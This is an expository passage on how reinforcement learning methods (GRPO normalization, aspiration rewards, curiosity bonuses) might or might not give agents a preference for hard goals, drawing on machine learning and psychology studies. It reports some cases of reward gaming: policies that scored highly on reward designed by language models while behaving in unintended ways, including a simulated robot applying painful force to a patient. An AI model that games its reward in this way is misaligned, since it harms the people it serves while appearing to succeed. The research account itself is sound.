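*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions "question-level difficulty bias". Advantages on these questions are larger for the rare answer in each group, but not on average. At p = 0.1, the average size of an advantage is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.6, compared with 1 at even odds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes the bias as larger advantages for very easy and very hard questions than for questions with even odds, without distinguishing the rare answer from the average one.

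The division also changes what training maximizes, from the average of the success rate p to the average of 2 arcsin(√p), as Thrampoulidis and colleagues show for large groups. It turns an update of p(1 − p) into one of √(p(1 − p)), so each small gain in p counts 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as much, and adding up those weights from 0 to p gives the arcsine formula. Going from 0 to 10 percent on a question raises this objective by 0.64, as does going from 90 to 100 percent, while going from 50 to 60 percent raises it by 0.20. "Difficulty bias" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the objective favours the last gains on easy questions as much as the first gains on hard ones.

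Some engineers give only hard questions extra weight in training, for example by multiplying each GRPO update by 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate on the question. The update is then nine times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. Training a model to get at least one of K attempts right has a similar effect, because it multiplies the ordinary update by K(1 − p)^(K−1). With eight attempts, the multiplier is almost five million times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. This weighting makes sense if users will try eight times, because they gain almost nothing from further progress on a question the model already answers correctly nine times in ten.

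When every question has a right answer that the model can learn, maximizing the arcsine objective and maximizing the success rate both produce a model that always succeeds. The two objectives can produce different models when chance makes perfect success impossible. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which should favour honest estimates. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO produced a model that gave 1 percent, the lowest available probability, to everything less likely than not, and 99 percent to everything more likely than not. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the estimates were accurate. The same pattern appeared when they trained a four-billion-parameter language model to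 predict the results of gene experiments. Its probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average with the division and by no more than 4 without it.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a rare success, but in these errors it has the opposite effect. Once a model leans toward "yes", its guesses earn very different rewards when the answer turns out to be "no". The standard deviation is then large, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The division can therefore change what a model finally does as well as how fast it learns, but it does not always give improbable events more weight.

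### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It removes the division by the standard deviation and a second division, by answer length, that had softened the penalty on long wrong answers. In the paper's experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and competition mathematics questions, rewards followed a similar course under both methods, but wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. Because the correction removes both divisions at once and its main benefit was shorter wrong answers, the experiment shows little about the effect of the difficulty bias itself.

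Training can also make a model's answers longer, which an observer might mistake for a taste for hard work. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. They used PPO, a method that compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of a group average. Every answer got the same penalty, yet the answers grew longer during training because a longer answer spread the penalty over more words.

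Researchers disagree about whether Dr. GRPO removes the difficulty bias. *DisCO* (2025) argues that the bias persists because each question still gets a weight of p(1 − p). Bay and Yearick describe the weighting as flat. Both descriptions fit the last column of the table, because the first refers to the size of the updates, which differs between questions, and the second to the value of each percentage point of improvement, which is the same for every question. If the aim is to raise average success, the updates should be smaller for very hard questions, where a small change in the logit barely changes p.

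The effect of the division depends on the questions. Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using records of how often a language model had solved each one in 64 attempts. For large groups, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent received 13.9 percent of all updating without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight answers, the division raised their share only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

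That simulation gave each of 6,000 imaginary questions its own logit and trained them for 150 steps. The quarter that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. Some of this gap may come from larger steps, since the division at least doubles every update unless the engineer lowers the learning rate. The simulated questions also had nothing in common, so practice on one could not affect another, whereas in a language model it can.

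### Small groups and hard questions

A hard question often produces no update. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards all equal the group average, so the model has nothing to learn from. With p = 0.05 and eight answers, this happens 66 percent of the time. There is also no update when all the answers are right. Fatemi and colleagues observed both cases in training. The part of GRPO's loss that depends on the answers stayed at zero on unsolvable problems, and it dropped to zero on easy ones once the model always solved them. A model therefore learns nothing from a problem that looks impossible until its first success, however much it might learn from that success.

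When a hard question produces a mixed group, the success gets less credit than it should. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why. A group of eight with at least one right answer has an average of at least 0.125, even if the true chance of success is 0.05. The right answer's advantage, before any division, is then at most 0.875 instead of 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation still leaves the advantage too small, at most 2.65 for a group of eight instead of the 4.36 that the true probability would give. On easy questions the error is reversed, and wrong answers get too little blame.

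Yang and colleagues also calculate that if difficulty is spread evenly and groups have at most eight answers, the estimated advantage in mixed groups is too low more than 78 percent of the time for questions with p below 0.25. This bias works against the one that Dr. GRPO removes, since it weakens the effect of rare successes instead of magnifying it.

The two kinds of bias are easy to confuse because Yang and colleagues count only mixed groups. If every answer in a group fails, the failures get an advantage of 0 when it should be slightly negative. The errors cancel when averaged over all groups, so an engineer who uses Dr. GRPO and keeps unanimous groups gets the right average update, apart from a constant that is the same for every question. Redrawing answers to the same question until a group is mixed, however, roughly triples the average update for a question with p = 0.05 and hardly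 changes it for one with p = 0.5. Bay and Yearick's simulation used this redrawing to represent DAPO, a method that discards unanimous groups, and success rates rose fastest on the hardest questions.

Yang and colleagues propose giving hard questions more weight, judging difficulty partly from the model's record in earlier batches. They report that this improved GRPO and several of its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Extra weight on hard questions can apparently help a model solve them, but the benchmarks do not measure whether the model would choose them.

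### From a larger update to a stronger value

A success can change an agent a great deal without making it value the goal more for being hard. Suppose the arm practises with the jar until it succeeds nine times in ten. The prediction error after a success falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the jar's value rises with its success rate to 0.9. This is the same as the tray's value, so the arm places no extra value on the jar for having once been hard.

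For a goal that starts with a 10 percent chance of success, the logit has to rise by 6.8 to reach 99 percent. For a goal that starts at 90 percent, it has to rise by only 2.4. Mastering the hard goal therefore takes nearly three times as much change, but the agent is acquiring a skill through this change, and it ends up with the same chance of success at both goals.

GRPO also does not directly train a model to prefer hard questions. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If one answer in ten is right, for example, its advantage is +3 and the other nine total −3. GRPO therefore strengthens only what distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones, and whatever all ten share, such as the question being hard, has no net effect on the update.

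If the agent chooses its own tasks, training usually pushes it toward easy ones, as it pushed the arm toward the tray. While the arm picks each goal equally often, a success at either goal counts the same, but the arm succeeds nine times as often with the tray.

Real training may stop before the estimates have settled, so luck can still affect them. Suppose 1,000 copies of the arm all start with an accurate estimate of 0.1 for the jar and stop learning after ten attempts. About 350 of them will never have succeeded, and their estimates will have fallen to 0.035. Others will have succeeded several times and will overvalue the jar. The average is still 0.1, so stopping early makes the copies differ without giving them a general preference for hard goals. If the copies could choose between jar and tray while learning, they would become biased against hard goals, because the unlucky ones would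 tend to abandon the jar and never correct their low estimates, while the lucky ones would keep trying it and correct their high ones.

### Blocking

The better argument for a lasting effect concerns which features of a situation get credit for a success. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then added a light to the noise before each shock. When the light later came on alone, these rats showed little fear of it, but rats trained with the light and noise together from the start did fear it. Kamin called this blocking.

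Rescorla and Wagner's learning model explains blocking with the prediction error. The animal's expectation is the sum of what all the cues present predict. Once the noise fully predicts the shock, the shock produces no error, so a light added to the noise gains nothing. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent will attach little value to a feature that first appears during successes it already expects, but it can attach a lot to one that first appears during surprising successes. Hard tasks supply more surprising successes, so they may have more influence on which features an agent comes to value.

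But the features that gain value need not be signs of difficulty. Suppose a twisting grip is the only way to get the ball out of the jar. The arm uses it in half of its attempts, and it works one time in five, for an overall success rate of 10 percent. The jar is present in every attempt, including those without the grip, which always fail. A learner that predicts reward by adding up the values of its cues will end with a value of 0 for the jar and 0.2 for the grip. If the arm had first tried the grip at the tray, where it makes no difference, the arm would already have predicted the reward from the tray, and the grip would have gained no value.

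Suppose the arm can use the same twisting grip at the tray. It expects 0.9 from the tray and another 0.2 from the grip, so it prefers to twist even though an ordinary grip works just as well. More practice at the tray would correct this, because the arm would keep getting less than it expected. If training has already stopped, the arm will keep using the harder grip on an easy task. It has learned to value a method that worked on a hard task, but only a choice between tasks would show whether it also values hard tasks.

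### Shared features and early habits

Neural networks make this kind of carry-over common, because an update made in one situation also changes the network's behaviour in others. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, presents a simple mathematical model of when a general habit of thought, in this case reasoning about how to get reward, will beat tricks that work on only one task. In the model, both improve with use, and practice in one environment spreads to similar ones. If the habit gives better results at the start and spreads at least as well as the tricks, training in more environments helps it win, even when it is rare at first.

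The post notes that the same model could describe other habits. Persistence is a plausible example, since trying a second method after the first fails could help on many kinds of hard problems. A habit of seeking out hard problems is less likely to spread this way, because it adds no reward when engineers choose the problems and usually reduces reward when the agent chooses them. The model rests on assumptions that the post calls unrealistic, such as that each attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or not at all, and nobody has yet tested it against real training.

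Luck may matter more early in training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine what it finally learns. A hard problem may have several solutions that the model is equally unlikely to find. Whichever succeeds first gets a large update, so the model tries it more often and has more chances to succeed with it again. A rare success can therefore have a lasting influence on how an agent pursues a goal, even if the goal's value later settles at the expected reward.

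### Is reward what the agent pursues?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but does not automatically become what an agent wants. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin, training strengthens its habits of spotting trash, picking it up and carrying it to the bin, so the robot may come to care about trash without ever caring about reward.

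Turner's essay is not about difficulty, but it implies that the effect of a hard-won success depends on what the agent was computing just before it. A reward would strengthen the agent's tendency to choose tasks partly because they are hard if it had chosen this one that way. If the agent was only working out how to grip a ball, the reward would strengthen the grip instead. A large prediction error would make either change bigger but would not determine which one occurs.

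Turner also points out that selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in training is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects scores as well as one that heads for the goal. Similarly, if only hard tasks were rewarded during training, reward alone could not distinguish an agent that sought difficulty from one that sought reward. Turner originally thought agents were unlikely to start pursuing reward early in training because they would not yet have the concept of reward. He later accepted that language models already have it from the text they learn from. They also have the concept of difficulty, and they were trained on plenty of writing in which people admire hard-won success, so reinforcement could strengthen a preference for hard tasks that the model already had to some degree.

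The replies in *When is reward ever the optimization target* dispute how far the history of reinforcement determines what an agent pursues. One reply gives the example of a network trained to choose between two levers, where only the left one gives reward. If the network has no memory or other input, it learns to choose left, and it goes on choosing left forever if the experimenter stops training and moves the reward to the right lever. But suppose the experimenter uses the same simple learning rule to train a network that receives its past rewards as input, and moves the reward between levers from time to time during training. If the reward moves again after training ends, this network tries the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, so its policy follows reward even though its weights no longer change.

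Another reply is that any capable agent that plans ahead will choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward, as people do, though imperfectly. Its author admits that this argument is theoretical and would be hard to test in people.

The lever example suggests how the two views would differ on difficulty. Suppose the ball in the jar was worth eleven points throughout training, and the experimenter then stopped the learning and made both balls worth one point. An arm that had only learned to go to the jar would keep going there, while one that had learned to follow its recent rewards would soon return to the tray. If capable agents mostly follow recent rewards, any preference for hard goals left over from training should disappear when they can see the reward for each choice, but it could still guide them when the reward is hidden or delayed.

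## Rewards measured against expectations

When the robot arm got a ball out of the jar, the prediction error changed its estimate a lot, but the reward was one point, the same as for the tray. An engineer could also add the prediction error to the reward. Suppose the arm gets one point for a ball, plus the prediction error, which is the result minus its estimate. If its estimates are 0.9 for the tray and 0.1 for the jar, a success is now worth 1.1 points at the tray and 1.9 at the jar.

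### Searching for a useful reward

An agent may do better at a task if its reward differs from what its designer wants. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses this idea to define an optimal reward. The designer scores an agent's whole life by a measure called fitness, and the optimal reward is whichever one leads a given learning agent to the highest average fitness across the environments it might face.

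In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 rewards tested, all those that beat the best reward based only on hunger also penalized thirst. But agents that got too much reward for not being thirsty ended up with low fitness.

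Engineers have language models write rewards as code, train an agent on each, and revise the best ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and describes agents that scored well by behaving in ways nobody wanted. Nine of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Such a search would also keep a bonus for surprising successes if the bonus raised the score, even if nobody wanted an agent that sought surprising successes.

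### Agents with expectations and aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward framework to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

reward = w1 × r + w2 × (r − Q) + w3 × (r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level set by the designer. The weights w1, w2 and w3 range from 0 to 1. An ordinary agent's reward includes only the first part.

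The agents lived on a seven-by-seven grid with walls, food worth one point, poison worth minus one, and sinkholes that were hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with a range of aspiration levels, and tuned each agent's learning rate and how much it explored at random. They ran every agent in 100 versions of the grid and judged it only by the task reward it collected. The table gives the averages for the best agent of each kind. The rows can't be compared with each other because the agents' lifetimes differed.

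| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Reaching the food sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Most of the improvement came from the aspiration level. Comparing rewards with expectations helped a lot when the food moved but little when it stayed in place.

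### Why dissatisfaction sped up learning

Dubey and colleagues explain the result with a corridor of four squares and food in the last one. An ordinary agent gets nothing in the first three squares, so it has no reason to prefer new squares to old ones and wanders until it finds the food by chance. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 in every empty square. The squares it has visited soon look worse than the untried ones, which still have a value of zero, so it keeps moving forward until it finds the food.

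A fixed aspiration level therefore works like optimism about anything untried. In a task that never ends, the two are mathematically equivalent. If γ is the discount per step, adding ρ/(1 − γ) to all of an aspiration-only agent's estimates turns its learning rule into the ordinary one. With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that starts out expecting 90 points from every action. Aspiration can therefore be reduced to optimistic starting estimates when the aspiration level is fixed, there is no expectation term and the starting estimates are high enough, although Dubey and colleagues report that it cannot. This optimism wears off as the agent gains experience, so it does not give the agent a lasting preference for anything.

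The other advantage is having far less to unlearn when the food moves. If an agent can stay with the food forever, its estimate of the value of staying climbs toward 100 with the task reward alone. The estimate settles at 5 with an aspiration level of 0.95, and at 1.04 if the agent also compares rewards with its expectations. In the corridor, the agent with only the task reward had still not found the new food 50 steps after the move.

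The ordinary agents were a fairly weak baseline, since they explored only by making random moves. In a separate experiment, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with noisy rewards. An ordinary agent collected 4,384 points, one with a fixed aspiration level collected 4,649, and one whose aspiration level rose on a schedule collected 4,796. But a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often collected the most, at 4,876.

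### When aspirations are too high or options too similar

The best aspiration level was 0.9 when the agent could stay with the food, but only 0.05 when reaching the food sent it elsewhere. If the level was too low, the agent rated empty squares as good enough and explored too little. If it was too high, the agent rated everything it tried as bad, including the way to the food.

On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, agents with aspiration alone averaged 103 points, compared with 130 for agents that also had expectations. To see why, Dubey and colleagues built a simpler version in which reaching the food always sent the agent back to the start. Each return brought another penalty, so agents came to value the start less and less, and some began to avoid the food that sent them there. One agent right next to the food had learned a route that took three steps instead of one.

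Expectations limited this problem because once an agent expected the start to be bad, getting nothing there was better than expected, which kept the estimate from falling too far. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life also helped, raising its average in the simpler version from 132 to 145. The three-step route came from a temporary error in the agent's estimates, though an observer might have mistaken it for a taste for difficulty. In a four-square demonstration of the same problem, the agent went back to the direct route with more experience.

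Aspirations did not help when the ten options were nearly equally good. The ordinary agent and the two with aspirations all collected about 4,790 points, but those with aspirations got much less internal reward. Dubey and colleagues compare this to people who are less satisfied when they have more choice. When the options kept changing, the agent with a constantly rising aspiration level earned the most task reward, 34,609 points against 32,220 for the ordinary agent, while its internal reward kept falling. Dubey and colleagues treat internal reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, and acknowledge that this blurs the difference between liking something and wanting it.

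### What the agent ends up preferring

None of these experiments offered an agent a choice between an easy and a hard goal with the same payoff, but the formula predicts what it would do. The calculation that follows applies the formula to the robot arm and is not one of Dubey and colleagues' results. The arm gets its reward in a single step, so there are no later rewards to consider. Its estimate for an option stops drifting when it equals the average reward the arm receives there. If m is the option's average task reward, then

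Q = w1 × m + w2 × (m − Q) + w3 × (m − ρ)

and solving for Q gives

Q = [(w1 + w2 + w3) × m − w3 × ρ] / (1 + w2)

The weights and the aspiration level are the same for every option, so the option with the highest average task reward also has the highest Q, and the arm still prefers the tray.

Setting w1 and w2 to 1 and w3 to 0 gives the arm from the start of this section, whose estimates settle at 0.9 for the tray and 0.1 for the jar. At the jar, a success earns 1.9 points and a failure loses 0.1, so the average reward is 0.1 × 1.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1. At the tray, it is 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The small penalties for the jar's many failures exactly offset the extra reward for its rare successes. The agent can therefore register a success as larger because it was unlikely, without coming to prefer unlikely options.

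This depends on disappointments counting as much as pleasant surprises. Suppose an engineer rewarded the arm for doing better than an accurate forecast of its success rate, but did not penalize it for doing worse. A success would then be worth 1 + k(1 − p), where k is the weight on surprise. This is the kind of difficulty premium described earlier that an agent gets only when it succeeds. With a large enough k, the arm would choose a moderately hard goal over one it was certain to achieve.

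In tasks with several steps, the expectation term does change the agent's preferences, making it favour quick rewards. By the same algebra, the term divides the discount factor by 1 + w2. With w2 = 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.1 percent of an immediate one, compared with 90 percent without the term. Hard goals often take longer to reach, so this would usually make the agent value them less.

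### Aspirations and the length of an episode

The aspiration term subtracts the same amount at every step. Whether this changes the best policy depends on whether the agent can affect the number of steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if every possible course of events from a given situation has the same length. Dubey and colleagues' agents had fixed lifetimes, so a constant penalty could affect how they learned but not which policy was best. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) uses a small example to show that a constant shift can help an agent find a good policy faster without changing which policy is best.

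But suppose each ball gives one point, the arm's episode ends as soon as it gets a ball, and it has practised until it never fails. Getting the ball from the tray takes 2 steps, and getting the one from the jar takes 12. With an aspiration penalty of 0.05 per step and no discounting, the tray is worth 0.9 and the jar 0.4. The arm would still choose the tray if the engineer raised the reward for the jar to 1.3 points. If the constant were instead a bonus of 0.05 per step, with both rewards at one point, the tray would be worth 1.1 and the jar 1.6. The arm would then choose the slower goal, and an experimenter who had not noticed the bonus might conclude that it valued difficulty.

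Constants like this have caused problems in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studies agents whose reward depends on how closely they resemble an expert. Agents given only positive rewards kept every episode going until time ran out and never learned the task, while in one environment, agents given only negative rewards tended to end the episode early without completing the task.

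When a program infers a reward from people's choices between equally long clips of behaviour, adding a constant to every step's reward raises both clips' totals equally. The choices therefore cannot reveal the constant, and an engineer may not know it is there. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this arbitrary constant can determine whether an agent tries to end an episode. One remedy is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever with a reward of zero, which makes all episodes equally long.

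### Happiness and unlikely wins

People's feelings also depend on their expectations. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose between guaranteed amounts of money and gambles, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of £28.51, but they were no happier at the end than at the start. Their happiness depended on recent rewards and expectations, and the prediction error from a gamble had more weight than the gamble's expected value. For a given prize, a win therefore felt better if the gamble's expected value was lower.

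The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), a preregistered independent replication, mostly confirmed the original results. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues again found, across four gambling experiments, that prediction errors affected mood more than expected values did.

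In these gambles the two possible outcomes were equally likely, so surprise depended only on the amounts at stake. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the odds as well. Their 75 participants bet on one of two racing cars, with random prizes and chances of winning that they had to learn from experience. Happiness tracked how unexpected a win was more closely than how far the payment exceeded expectations. But participants considered both the chances and the prize when choosing a car. When the chances stayed constant, they picked the car with the higher expected value 82 percent of the time. They enjoyed unlikely wins more but did not generally seek them out, much as the formula predicts for the arm.

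Success can also feel good when it earns no money. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021) had 33 people steer a cursor past barriers that did not affect their earnings. On a scale from 0 to 100, their happiness averaged 63.5 after a clean run and 60.0 after a collision. The researchers adjusted the speed to keep everyone's success rate near 70 percent, so the experiment does not show whether a harder run would have felt better.

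A pleasant surprise can also affect what people choose later. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played another set with similar odds. Among people who described their moods as unstable, those who had won on the wheel later preferred the second set of machines, while those who had lost preferred the first. Eldar and colleagues suggest that a good mood makes rewards seem larger, so people learn to overvalue whatever they do in that mood. After a hard-won success, someone might therefore overvalue the next thing they did, even if it was easy.

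## Bonuses for rare states and new behaviour

When a task gives a reward only at the end, an agent that starts by moving at random may never earn it and so have nothing to learn from. Engineers often add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching states that are rare, new or badly predicted. States that are hard to reach tend to be all three, so the bonus can unintentionally reward difficulty.

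### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. A common choice is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, multiplied by a constant that sets the size of the bonus. With the constant at 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that an agent's statistical uncertainty about a state shrinks at this rate as visits add up. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for visiting states it is uncertain about, with rarity as the measure of uncertainty.

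Suppose the robot arm has tried the tray and the jar 100 times each, and each time it holds a ball it gets a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has held that ball before. It has held the tray's ball 90 times and the jar's 10 times, so another success earns about 0.11 at the tray and 0.32 at the jar. The jar's ball earns three times as much only because it is hard to get. But the arm succeeds at the jar only one time in ten, so an attempt earns an average of 0.095 at the tray and 0.032 at the jar. In general, after A attempts at a goal with success probability p, the next attempt earns an average of about p/√(pA), or √(p/A). Two goals have the same average bonus when the arm has tried each in proportion to its chance of success, so an arm that pursued only this bonus would try the tray nine times as often as the jar. If the engineer counted attempts instead of successes, difficulty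 would not affect the bonus.

A video game hardly ever shows exactly the same screen twice, so almost every N would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced N with a pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates the probability of a screen just before the agent sees it (ρ) and just after (ρ′), and the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). If the estimate barely changes, the agent has in effect already seen many similar screens. A screen whose probability rises from 10 to 11 percent has a pseudo-count of about 9, while one whose probability rises from 1 to 5 percent has a pseudo-count of about 0.24.

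They tried the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero points. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

### Surprisal and prediction error

Other bonuses depend on how badly the agent predicted what would happen. One is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent had assigned to what it saw. If the arm predicts its success rates correctly, a success has a surprisal of 2.30 at the jar and 0.11 at the tray. But a miss at the tray gets the same bonus as a success at the jar, because the two are equally unlikely. Another bonus uses the squared error, which is (1 − p)² after a success and p² after a miss. The table compares both with the visit-count bonus after 100 attempts at each goal.

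| Bonus | Success at the tray | Success at the jar | Average attempt at the tray | Average attempt at the jar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√N | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| Surprisal | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Surprisal and squared error give a much larger bonus for a success at the jar than at the tray, but the average bonus per attempt is the same for both goals. The average squared error is p(1 − p), which is Atkinson's curve again, and average surprisal also peaks at even odds. Suppose the arm gets one point for a ball plus half the surprisal. The tray is then worth 1.06 and a certain ball is worth 1, so the arm would choose the slightly harder goal. This preference could last, because the average surprisal of a truly random outcome never falls. But the bonus rewards difficulty only when it makes the outcome uncertain, and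 it also rewards uncertainty without difficulty, so tossing a coin for no prize gives more surprisal on average than trying for either ball.

Real agents do not know the odds, so a neural network learns to predict the next screen, or a summary of it, and the agent's bonus is the network's error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why the error might be large. The network may have seen few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the network may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find a good solution. Only a lack of examples is a good reason to explore. It is also the reason most closely tied to difficulty, because an agent rarely reaches a hard state, so the network sees few examples of it.

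An agent can learn to play well when its only reward is its prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents that used one method of summarizing the screen outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, the agent learned to stay alive because knocking out bricks creates less and less familiar patterns, while losing brings back a wall it has seen many times.

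The researchers suggest that game designers arrange for good play to lead to new things. Sometimes the link is more accidental. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, one agent bowled better than agents trained on the score, probably because the scoreboard flashed unpredictably after a strike. Strikes are hard to get, so the bonus followed difficulty in that game, but only because of how the display worked. In Pong, the agent kept the rally going instead of trying to win.

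### The noisy TV

A random outcome stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it, so an agent rewarded for finding unpredictable outcomes can get stuck seeking it out. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined agent that cannot stop watching static. OpenAI compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

In their study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms and gave it one point for reaching the room farthest away. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the goal. With one, it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then built the trap by adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

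The trap also arose by accident in Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers often make the game's controls "sticky", so that they sometimes repeat the previous action, to stop agents from memorizing a fixed series of moves. An agent in a doorway then cannot predict which room it will be in next. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues found that agents with a bonus for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. These agents averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for agents with no bonus.

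An agent that stays in front of the television instead of crossing the maze has taken the easier option, because it can change the channel at any time.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation avoids the trap by using a prediction problem with no randomness. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the predictor's squared error. Since a given screen always produces the same numbers, a large error mostly means the screen is unfamiliar.

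Burda and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit in varying proportions. The more examples of the other digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error on new pictures of that digit.

With this bonus, agents averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human average of 4,753. The bonus also helped a great deal in Venture, but made little difference in Solaris or Pitfall!. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training. All of them helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but in most of the other games with hard-to-find rewards they did no better than an agent that simply makes occasional random moves. In easier games, the pseudo-count bonus usually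 lowered the score, so a bonus for rarity seems to distract agents in some environments.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept returning to dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and wrote that it "might be related" to dangerous states being "difficult to achieve", and therefore rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones.

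This looks more like a preference for difficulty than any other behaviour that exploration bonuses have produced. If the explanation is right, though, difficulty matters only because it makes a state rare. An experimenter could test the explanation by training the predictor on thousands of pictures of the agent in mid-jump. The bonus should then disappear, although the jump would be as hard as before. Burda and colleagues describe the behaviour only briefly and do not test the explanation.

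These agents also lost little by dying. The researchers did not cut off an agent's expected future bonuses at "game over", because it can go on discovering things in its next life. In their curiosity study, they describe death under this arrangement as something to avoid "only if it is boring". The agents therefore had less reason to stay away from skulls, whether or not they got any extra reward for danger.

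*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the dancing a version of the noisy TV problem. In both cases a bonus can draw the agent away from the task, but the causes seem to differ. The static on a noisy TV never becomes predictable, whereas the predictor should improve a little every time the agent jumps over a skull.

### When a bonus outlasts its use

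Most exploration bonuses fade with experience. Suppose the arm gets an extra 40/√N points for the ball in the jar, where N is the number of times it has held that ball, while the ball in the tray has become too familiar to earn a bonus. The arm does better at the jar as long as that ball brings more than nine points in total, which is true until the arm has held it 25 times. If training continues after that, the arm will learn to go back to the tray. But if the engineer stops training after ten successes, the arm may keep reaching into the jar even though it no longer gets a bonus.

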